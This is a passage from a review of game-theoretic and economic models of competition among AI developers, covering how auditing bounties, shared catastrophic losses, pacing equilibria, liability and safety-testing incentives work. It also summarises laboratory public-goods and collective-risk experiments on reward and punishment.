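The bounty fails even though it rewards auditors for catching unsafe companies, which the government wants them to be able to do. Good auditors deter companies from being unsafe, which leaves no one to catch and so no bounty to collect. Auditors then stop investing in good tests, and companies become unsafe again. In this example, the bounty doesn't cover the cost of a good audit even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would, but only until companies became safer in response.

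Vigilant incentives pay auditors to deter companies from being unsafe. When companies are safe only under good auditors, good auditors keep their payment and poor ones lose it. The scheme is weaker when companies are always safe, because poor auditors then keep the payment without doing the work. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent, and unsafe companies returned for a while. Paying part of the money as bounties made matters worse, and the scheme broke down when bounties made up a fifth of the total.

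Bova and colleagues compare the auditing scheme with a government regulator that has the same 60% detection rate. Unlike the auditors, the regulator eliminated unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but it also slowed companies much more often when the risk was low. Auditors mostly stopped working carefully where they could not deter carelessness, which happened to limit over-regulation. Whether this is an advantage depends on the definition of over-regulation. When Bova and colleagues added public harm equal to 20% of the benefit of having the new technology early, over-regulation mattered less and the auditing scheme did much more good.

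The scheme addresses the token tests that undermine plain rewards, but only if the government discovers the dangers that auditors miss. Suppose it discovers a fraction q of the unsafe companies that poor auditors pass. Where companies are safe only under good auditors, a good audit is worthwhile if q times the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than 83% of these companies. If it discovers half, the payment has to be above 2. Dangerous abilities may go unnoticed for a long time after release, so a government would need its own testers or a good system for reporting incidents.

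Journalists could help expose failures. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or regulators, but they too must decide whether a proper investigation is worth the effort.

### More firms, and firms that change course

Most of these results come from pairs drawn from a large population, but Han and colleagues also extended the original game to more firms. With five firms in each race and s = 1.5, the upper end of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe firm is enough to take the prize from all the others. The lower end stays at 0.33. More competitors therefore make voluntary safety harder without changing when safety is better for the group.

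That calculation still draws its groups from 100 firms. If the five firms are the whole industry, a lone unsafe firm wins the only race, and copying the best earner favours unsafe development at nearly any risk. But the model uses expected payoffs. At a risk of 0.9, firms would usually see the unsafe firm fail, which might discourage them from copying it.

Auditing was also less effective in small industries. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of companies from 50 to 10, chance influenced behaviour more, and fewer auditors worked carefully in the dilemma zone. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that networks can also change the results.

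Most strategies in these models are fixed for the whole race. The original paper includes one exception, in which a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. This hardly helps in a short race, because the unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and stays there. Real developers can change course when they fall behind, catch up or receive a worrying test result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has people play a version that allows this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends that version to more than two developers, but still places the risk on the unsafe one.

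### A loss shared by all

The most doubtful assumption for frontier developers is that a setback hurts only the firm that caused it. Han and colleagues tested this assumption by letting a disaster also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. This did not move the boundaries in short races, but it made unsafe behaviour more common in long ones. Without monitoring, firms that copied their rival's last move could compete successfully with unsafe firms at risks above 0.25 if losses were private, but only above 0.5 if losses were fully shared.

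The result for short races is less reassuring than it seems. A safe firm with an unsafe rival has already lost the race, so it has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. The model doesn't give it the prize if the unsafe firm fails. If it did, the dilemma zone for s = 1.5 would end at a risk of 0.54 instead of 0.78. A fully shared loss would then move the boundary back to 0.78.

Frontier developers also have existing businesses to lose. The next table shows the risk above which a firm does better by being safe, assuming two firms that each have a business worth half the prize.

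| What a disaster destroys besides the prize | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | almost 1 |
| The careless firm's business | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Both businesses, and two careless firms are no more dangerous than one | 0.44 | almost 1 |
| Both businesses, and each careless firm adds its own risk | 0.44 | 0.50 |

A shared loss therefore helps keep careful firms careful, but it may do nothing to stop a firm whose rival is already careless. If one careless firm creates as much danger as two, the second firm can improve its chance of winning by being careless too, without adding to the danger.

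*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. In its model, a worse shared catastrophe widens the range of cases in which firms rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, finds that above a certain level of risk each would pause even if the other kept racing. The last two rows of the table suggest one way to reconcile these findings, since pausing alone makes sense if continuing would add to the danger.

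*Strategic Preemption* also finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to rush. In the simple race game, too, if two firms split the prize equally whoever won, an unsafe firm could no longer gain at a safe rival's expense, and the dilemma zone would vanish. Developers are unlikely to agree to an equal split, but giving the losers even a less-than-equal share would weaken the temptation to be unsafe.

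Shared losses weaken the case against punishment. In the example with existing businesses, firms are better off if all are safe once the risk exceeds 0.17, compared with 0.33 when only the prize is at stake, so over-regulation is possible across a smaller range of risks. Punishment that slows rivals still works because it affects who wins, regardless of who suffers from a disaster.

Voluntary agreements work less well. They rely on firms threatening to be unsafe if a rival refuses to sign. If each careless firm adds to a shared danger and the risk is above 0.5, a firm that carried out this threat would hurt itself. A rival that understood this could refuse to sign and expect the others to stay careful. Firms that plan ahead may find better ways to restrain one another, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms adjust their speed as the race goes on.

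Vigilant pay for auditors is the most robust scheme. When Bova and colleagues let a disaster hit all the companies, disasters became more likely, which enlarged the dilemma zone, but auditors could also deter carelessness more easily. Vigilant pay was then much more likely to make companies better off overall.

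## Economic models of AI firms that look ahead

Unlike the imitation models, most economic models assume that each firm foresees how its rivals will react. In these models, firms can sometimes restrain one another without an outside institution, because each expects that if it speeds up, the others will too. Most of this work concerns safety or the pace of development in general, and only one of the models below includes a test that a firm can run before release.

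### Capability against safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

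There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) either stays constant or grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

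Development costs nothing in this model. A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βA′). (The letters r, α and β have new meanings here.) The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are both at the threshold advance at speed g, so the frontier never gets ahead of safety. If they are tied slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed while the leader holds back, though the leader sometimes sprints briefly first.

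### Three ranges of risk

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant h and the firms start level with the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β), and the present value of each firm's profits, per unit of initial profit, is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but can end at any moment, so the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + h). Pacing is worth more when

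h > (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this boundary, lasting restraint is impossible, because a firm that races can secure at least the racing value whatever its rival does.

There is a second, higher boundary. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and level with the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader paces for a short time t, it avoids a chance ht of losing everything, but it gives up capability worth about (1 − g)αt of its later profits. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile, even against a rival that never does, when

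h > (1 − g)α.

Between the two boundaries, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.444 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | Racing and pacing |
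| 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.308 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.75, the threat of future racing can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until the other races, then races forever. A firm that raced first would get 0.364 instead of 0.400. The threat is believable because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race too.

These firms lose nothing by keeping the threat in place, unlike the punishers in the imitation models, and carrying it out is in their own interest. The models also differ in how shared danger affects testing. When five firms form a single group and copy whoever earns more, the size of a shared loss has no effect on whether they test. Firms that look ahead compare their own prospects with and without restraint, so a greater danger makes restraint easier.

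But the punishment endangers people outside the firms. If a firm mistook a rival's progress for a breach, both could end up racing permanently, because the punishment, as modelled, never ends.

### When the firms prefer to race

At a hazard of 0.25, two racing firms face a 22% chance of disaster in each unit of time and are certain to have one eventually. Both still prefer racing to pacing because their profits grow faster until the disaster happens. Rivalry is therefore not the problem, and neither threats between the firms nor a promise can help.

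A fine imposed after the disaster would also come too late, since the firms would have no profits left to pay it. A levy on profits earned while the frontier is above the threshold could work. With the numbers in the table, a levy of just over 10% would make pacing worth more than racing, as would a subsidy to pacing firms of just over 11% of their profits. Either policy would require someone to know where the threshold is, which safety tests are partly meant to establish.

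Faster progress in safety also helps. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the boundaries would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.75 would then rule out racing as an equilibrium. Paying for shared test methods might raise g. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that if the hazard starts near zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

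Pacing is also harder to start when one firm is ahead, because the leader has to let its rival catch up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.340 per unit of initial profit if it slows down and 0.345 if it races. If safety is far enough behind, the leader never slows down, even when its rival would be willing to pace after catching up. So an agreement is easier to reach before the frontier has moved far beyond what developers know how to make safe.

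### Hidden progress

In the models so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a developer may have a much better AI system inside the company than the one it sells. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability.

The lag gives a firm time to race in secret. By the time its rival notices and responds, the firm has a lead of 1 − g times the lag, and it keeps that lead because both then develop at full speed. With a hazard of 0.75 and the other numbers from the table, pacing can last only if the lag is below about 0.27 units of time. Two racing firms' profits would grow by about 30% in that time, so if their profits tripled every year, the longest workable lag would be about three months. The limit falls to 0.09 units at a hazard of 0.6 and rises to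 0.61 at 0.9. At hazards above the second boundary, pacing can survive any lag, though two firms that expect each other to race may still race.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Testing a finished model shortly before release would do much less, since a rival would learn nothing early if the developer published the results only at release.

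The model also assumes that a hidden capability is harmless until the firm deploys it. That is too optimistic, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test. By ignoring harm before deployment, the model leaves out another reason to inspect the companies early.

### When a firm can't restart

A firm can credibly threaten to race in the future only if it can speed up again after slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that stopping is final, because a firm that disbands its research teams and gives up its infrastructure may be unable to rebuild them. In this model, the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it, and ends once both firms have stopped.

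If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the firms will race only up to a certain level of hazard. In one example where the hazard rises as technology advances, two firms that always split the market equally stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the more capable firm takes a larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. Weakening the link between being ahead and winning customers would therefore reduce the risk the firms are willing to take.

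Stopping is less attractive to a firm when its rival takes longer to notice. The firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains exposed to a disaster until the rival notices and stops too. If this delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens. If it is short, they eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, speeding up detection can initially make things worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation. Speeding it up further makes it safe enough to stop first. In the pacing model, by contrast, shorter lags never make restraint harder.

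The analysis of trust covers only two firms, and trust is probably harder to sustain among five. If a developer were 90% sure it could trust each of its four rivals, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 66% sure it could trust all four.

### More firms and fewer resources for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

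A much simpler contest illustrates the effect. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of its budget it spent on safety. If firms care only about winning safely, two firms each spend 33% of their budgets on speed and five spend 44%. If a disaster would also harm every firm as much as a safe win would benefit the winner, these figures fall to 20% and 29%, so a shared loss makes firms more careful but doesn't remove the effect of competition. A merger that reduced five firms to four would make little difference in either case.

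Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 150, and half of all attempts end in disaster. The winner loses 25 on average. But a firm would lose 75 on average if it left the race to an equally careless rival, so it stays in. All the firms would be better off if none raced.

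In an industry below the critical size, giving each firm more money or computing power reduces the danger of AGI when it arrives, because the firms use enough of it for safety. In a larger industry, the same support increases the danger, so general subsidies would be a poor reward. A payment that depends on proper testing is different because a firm can't earn it by spending everything on speed.

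One firm can also reduce the danger by credibly committing to slow down, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Firms that imitate others would instead speed up if the cautious firm earned less. According to UChicago Harris, a cautious, publicly supported developer could have a similar effect on private firms. The number of firms is therefore an incomplete guide to the danger, because an additional firm that puts safety first may make the others more careful.

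*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future profits, the harm that a firm's risk-taking imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. A charge for creating danger addresses the harm to others, while sharing the winner's prize weakens the contest. Neither does much about impatience, which is a reason to set some minimum standard even if the firms have stopped competing.

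### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) has the economic model closest to safety testing before release. Two firms can each release an AI model now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. Early release reveals whether the AI model is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after one period of harm. Testing never identifies a safe model as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

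The next table applies their formulas to a case in which tests are perfect and the two models share the same flaws, so both are safe or both are unsafe. They have a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm serving the whole market earns 1 per period if its model is safe and pays 1 in liability if it is unsafe. A firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market. Each figure is the firm's expected profit over the two periods.

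| What the firm does | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 0.175 | 0.260 |
| Tests first | 0.090 | 0.225 |

Each firm does better to release now, whatever the other does, so both release untested models and get 0.175 each, although they would get 0.225 each if both tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A perfect test doesn't prevent it, because the firms know that testing would protect them from liability but still don't want to lose customers.

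A reward for testing would have to exceed 0.085 per firm to make testing the better choice regardless of what the rival did. Raising the liability for an unsafe release from 1 to just over 1.31 would have the same effect, and firms that ran perfect tests would never have to pay it. Reducing the early firm's market share to 61% would also be enough. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch suppliers could therefore encourage testing, even if those rules did not address testing directly.

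If the liability were between about 1.06 and 1.31, each firm would do what it expected the other to do, whether that was testing or releasing early. Choi and colleagues attribute the outcome in which both release early to a fear of missing out. In this range, the firms might need only a credible way to assure each other that they will wait, for instance by having an evaluator confirm that tests are under way.

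Similar models make a race more likely. If the two firms' flaws were unrelated in the example above, it would also be an equilibrium for both firms to test, even with a liability of 1. When models share their flaws, both are more likely to be safe together, which makes competition for customers more important.

With imperfect tests, firms may instead free-ride on a rival's release. Suppose the chance of a shared flaw is 62%, tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market. If its rival releases now, a firm gets 0.07 by also releasing and 0.15 by waiting to see what happens. Both firms wait, although they would earn more in total if both released early.

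This free riding is less worrying than the kind in public-goods games. It costs the firms some profit, but Choi and colleagues show that society also does best when both firms wait, provided the possible harm to society is very large and the later period isn't weighted too much more heavily than the first. The danger is greater if one firm does release, because its rival then relies on a test carried out on the public.

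Firms may not use poor tests. For a single firm that values both periods equally, a test that catches less than half of unsafe models has no effect on its decision. The firm either releases the model at once, which reveals whether it is safe, or never releases it. This result depends on the firm being able to withdraw the model, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. That complicates one of the paper's policy suggestions, public support for open models to reduce the advantage of moving first.

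Choi and colleagues also derive how large the liability should be for a single firm. If an unsafe model does harm D to society, and a safe one benefits consumers by C for every unit of profit, the right liability is D/(1 + C). It is less than the full harm because the firm doesn't receive the full benefit of a safe model either. If D is 10 and C is 1, the liability is 5. The right liability may be more than the firm can pay, and it doesn't remove the advantage of being first. They therefore conclude that direct regulation of releases may be necessary.

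### Safety for business customers

Developers also sell access to their models to other businesses, which may pay more for safer models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider whose customers compete with each other. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for example through additional training, and then bargains with each customer over fees. Customers can add their own safety training before they compete. Only the customers bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

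The provider's safety work benefits every customer, but bargaining gives the provider only part of that value. Suppose it receives half of the gains from each deal, customers pay by subscription, and quadrupling its safety work only doubles the benefit to them. As long as customers still do some safety work themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does about a quarter of the amount that would maximise total industry profits. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately, so they don't reach such a deal.

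Competition among the customers has the opposite effect. Each customer invests in safety partly to win sales from the others, so together they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. This differs from the AGI race because accidents directly reduce the profits of the customer that has them, and there is no large prize for finishing first. Competition can still reduce total investment in safety by leaving the customers with less profit to protect.

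Having more customers can also encourage the provider to invest in safety, since each improvement benefits more of them. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety work that the customers do none. A subsidy should then go to the provider, but if customers are still investing, subsidising them raises the total level of safety.

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards and fines for accidents can also raise investment without public spending on subsidies. But they reduce profits, and a standard that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or lead businesses not to use its AI model. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which rules out tests done only for show.

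## Laboratory experiments on reward and punishment in groups

Researchers have also had small groups of people play public-goods games for real money, which shows how people behave without assuming how they make decisions. Many of these groups have four to six members, about as many as there are frontier developers. Players often pay to punish free riders even when they have nothing to gain by it. Rewards have worked as well as punishment in some experiments and faded in others, probably because the experiments differed in how much a reward was worth and whether players could recognise one another.

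### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so a player who contributed all 20 gave up a net 12. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

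| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players paid to punish others they did not expect to meet again, and they punished most heavily those who contributed furthest below the other players' average. Players who cared only about money would never pay for such punishment, so nobody would have reason to fear it. The results were similar in an extra version of the experiment in which no two players met twice.

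Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine contributing 16 francs in a group where two members gave 14 and 18 francs and the fourth gave 2. Asked to imagine then meeting the fourth member, people rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average fell to 3.8 when the first three contributions were only 3 to 7 francs.

When groups that had played ten rounds without punishment gained the option to punish, the threat sharply raised their contributions in the next round, before anyone had punished. Imitation models leave out this kind of anticipation.

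In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round, and groups with changing members did so from the ninth. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in groups with changing members. The case for punishment among rivals therefore depends partly on how long they have to learn what the others will tolerate.

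### Rewards that only move money

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) compared rewards with punishment directly, again in groups of four. Each player received six tokens per round and could keep each one for 10 cents or contribute it, which gave every member of the group 5 cents. After ten ordinary rounds, the groups played ten more with a second stage, in which each player received six further tokens to keep or spend on the others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 10 cents, and each token spent on punishment took 10 cents away. Nine groups played each version.

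The table uses Sefton and colleagues' published group figures for the last ten rounds. The final column includes the cost of punishing.

| What players could do | Share of tokens contributed | In the last round | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Reward | 59% | 20% | 86% |
| Punish | 59% | 51% | 70% |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 87% |

Rewards and punishment raised average contributions equally, but contributions under rewards collapsed towards the end. By then players had almost stopped giving rewards, spending only 3% of their second-stage tokens on them in the last round, down from 41% at first. This is a little surprising, because rewards seemed to encourage recipients. A player who received one token's worth of reward contributed about one token more in the next round, compared with about a tenth of a token more after an equal punishment.

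Punishment left groups poorer than they would have been without any incentives, because each token spent on it reduced the group's earnings by 20 cents. Two of the nine groups did more than half of the punishing. Without those two, the average would still have been only 77% of the maximum.

Groups differed widely around these averages. Only the version with both rewards and punishment clearly raised contributions. The higher contributions under punishment alone could be due to chance, and the evidence for an effect of rewards alone is weak.

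### Rewards that create value

Rewards did much better in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009). In this experiment, 192 students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of four, without being told when the game would end. As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributing all 20 units cost a player a net 12. After each round, players in some groups could pay 4 units to give another member 12, or to take 12 away. Each player kept the same identifying number, so everyone could see who had done what to them.

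| What players could do | Groups that reached full contribution |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 of 16 |
| Punish | 8 of 10 |
| Reward | 8 of 11 |
| Both | 9 of 11 |

The use of rewards increased over the 50 rounds. Groups that could reward also earned far more, and the poorest group with rewards alone earned more than the richest with punishment alone. Much of that gap came from the rewards themselves. If all four players reward one another, each gains 24 units per round, twice what each gains from the public good when everyone contributes. Earnings under rewards and under punishment did not differ significantly as a share of the maximum that each version allowed.

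When players could both reward and punish, groups that were more likely to reward good contributors contributed more. Groups that were more likely to punish poor contributors did not contribute more, and they tended to earn less. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions of the experiment, because it covers only ten groups and players chose for themselves how much to reward and punish.

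Players punished people who contributed less than the rest of the group, regardless of how much the group contributed, but gave rewards mostly to people who contributed at least 16 of their 20 units. Rewards therefore gave everyone a reason to contribute nearly everything, whereas punishment only gave them a reason not to contribute less than others. If AI developers behaved the same way, punishing each other would do little to improve testing when all of them tested equally badly.

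### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in how much the other players had to spend to make contributing worthwhile. The next table gives the cost to a player of contributing everything and the least the other three could spend to cancel it out. For the experiment by Fehr and Gächter, the figures apply when the other three contribute everything.

| Experiment | Cost of contributing everything | Spending by the others that cancels it out |
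|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter (punishment) | 12 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Sefton and colleagues (either tool) | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Rand and colleagues (either tool) | 12 units | 4 units |

The price of punishment alone can make a large difference to how well it works. Sefton and colleagues report a later finding by Fehr and Gächter that contributions drifted slightly downwards when punishment cost the punisher as much as the target. When the target lost three times as much as the punisher paid, contributions rose to nearly 100%.

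The price of a reward also determines whether players gain by exchanging rewards. In the experiment by Sefton and colleagues, two players who reward each other only swap 10 cents, so neither gains. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, each gains 8 units, so both have a reason to continue.

A player can return a favour only if they know who did it. Sefton and colleagues listed the players in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation. When players keep the same identifying number in every round, a player who stops contributing or giving rewards can expect the others to respond.

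A player who knows which round is last has no selfish reason to give a reward in it, because nobody can return the favour afterwards. Playing for longer doesn't solve this problem. Sefton and colleagues ran a few extra groups with 20 rounds of incentives instead of ten, and in the last round the groups with rewards contributed 11% of their tokens, compared with 65% for those with punishment.

Because Rand and colleagues changed the price, the identities and the ending together, their results do not show which change made rewards effective. Summaries of other experiments suggest that the size of the incentive also matters. According to Okada and colleagues, very large rewards and punishments produce similar levels of cooperation, while punishment sometimes does better at intermediate sizes. When an institution hands out the incentives, both rewards and punishments reduce free riding, and punishment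 has the stronger effect, according to *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016).

AI developers know one another and deal with one another repeatedly, with no agreed end, all of which favours rewards. A reward would still have to bring the recipient a gain larger than the giver's loss. A cash prize paid out of rivals' fees only moves money from some developers to another. Sharing a good method for testing models might save the recipient months of work at very little loss to the giver, so it is closer to the rewards that lasted in the experiments.

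### Revenge and punishment of contributors

In all three experiments, some players punished people who had contributed more than average. Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire suggested several reasons besides mistakes. Some players may have wanted to earn more than the others. Free riders may have punished contributors because they expected contributors to punish them, and players who had been fined in one round may have taken revenge in the next on whoever seemed likely to have fined them.

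When low contributors punish high ones, researchers call it antisocial punishment. Its frequency varies greatly between societies. Rand and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, which found it rare among participants in the United States and Britain but quite common in places such as Greece and Oman. Rand and colleagues argue that punishment could easily leave groups worse off where antisocial punishment is common. Pal and Hilbe note that, more generally, groups in experiments with punishment have often earned less than groups without it.

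Anonymity protected punishers in the experiments by Fehr and Gächter and by Sefton and colleagues, because the targets learned only the total punishment they had received. Frontier developers would rarely have this protection. A company that cut off a careless rival's access to computing power could expect the rival to know who was responsible and to retaliate. Rand and colleagues suggest that people who lack anonymity will probably punish less and reward more.

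Punishment can also enforce behaviour that benefits nobody. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) used a game in which contributing was inefficient, and found that punishment helped to sustain contributions anyway. The equivalent among AI developers would be an industry that punished companies for skipping a customary test that no longer finds problems.

In an experiment with 950 people, *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) found that promising people a bonus for punishing others undermined cooperation. One player could either keep $20 or split it equally with a second. A third player, who stood to earn the bonus, could then take some of the first player's money, whatever the first had chosen. The first player may have seen little point in sharing to avoid a fine when the third had a financial reason to impose one anyway. Bounties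 for auditors already performed badly in the race models, and this result is a further argument against them unless auditors have to prove that a company did something wrong.

Punishing people through a common fund avoids some of the personal revenge. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012), groups of five could use either a fund or individual punishment. Most players chose the fund when it also fined contributors who had paid nothing towards punishment. This matches the prediction of Sasaki and colleagues' model, in which a punishment fund lasted only if it could fine those who left others to pay the fee.

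Some incentives cost the players nothing. In *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011) told some groups of six that they would reveal the two least generous players after ten rounds, and told other groups that they would reveal the two most generous. Each policy raised contributions by about 50%. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) achieved high cooperation over many rounds with only a message appealing to players' goodwill. A public comparison of how thoroughly each developer tests its models would be inexpensive to try, provided it measured real testing.

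### Games with a shared loss

In the games so far, each contribution brings some benefit, but in the collective-risk game contributions help only if the group reaches its target. In their version, Milinski and colleagues set the target at half the players' combined money. They tested three levels of risk, with ten groups of six players at each level.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected savings if nobody pays | Savings if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
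|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 5 of 10 |

The failures at the lowest risk are easy to understand, since players expected to keep more by paying nothing. At 50%, there was no financial advantage either way. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half of the groups failed even though success was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

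As in Santos and Pacheco's model, higher risk made success more likely. But contributing cost half of a player's money in the experiment, compared with a tenth in the five-firm example. A contribution is worthwhile only if its chance of being decisive is above c/r, which is 0.2 in the five-firm example and would be 0.56 with the experiment's cost and highest risk. If safety testing costs a company only a small part of what an accident would destroy, it should therefore be easier to sustain than the contributions in the experiment were.

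Jiang and colleagues added fines to a similar game with a 50% chance of loss, and also varied group size. Players could pay 0, 1 or 2 units in each round. Anyone who paid nothing in a round was fined 3 units with a fixed probability, and the group shared a cost of 1 unit for each fine. The players did not decide whom to punish, so these fines resemble those of a regulator that can detect only some violations.

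Without fines, one in ten five-person groups reached the target, the same share as in Milinski and colleagues' experiment at that risk. When fines were certain, every ten-person group succeeded. This is encouraging, but only 16 ten-person groups took part across all the chances of a fine, so the result rests on very few groups.

Jiang and colleagues found that contributions rose as soon as there was any chance of a fine, but the effect was strong only when that chance was above about 80%. A simple calculation suggests a much lower threshold. In a group of five, skipping one payment saves 1 unit and costs, on average, 3.2 units times the probability of a fine. A player who cares only about money should therefore stop skipping payments once that probability is above 31%, even without considering the target. Players who paid nothing tended to underestimate their chance of a fine.

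In the earlier calculation, a payer had to detect more than 30% of token tests to make real testing worthwhile. But developers might gamble on escaping detection, as the students did, and the payer would then have to catch many more. Companies with lawyers and compliance staff may judge the odds better than students do, though they may also have more ways to avoid getting caught.

Fines also reduced generosity. As fines became more likely, fewer players paid nothing, but fewer also paid 2 units. In the groups of ten where fines were certain, 87% of players paid exactly 1 unit, the smallest amount that avoided a fine. A legal minimum for safety testing might similarly become the normal amount of testing, so it would have to be enough on its own.

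Cooperation also depends on whether a group knows how much it must do to avoid disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that when players knew where a dangerous threshold was, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain, even if they did not know how bad the consequences would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty, so research on how many of them must test, and how thoroughly, could do more for cooperation than research on how severe an industry-wide accident would be.

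*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups also did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped the more cooperative players keep contributing when the group was falling behind.

Unequal groups may rely too heavily on their poorer members. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) found that the poor contributed disproportionately in a collective-risk game. A small reward budget had a similar effect in the earlier example of five unequal firms.

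### How the models compare

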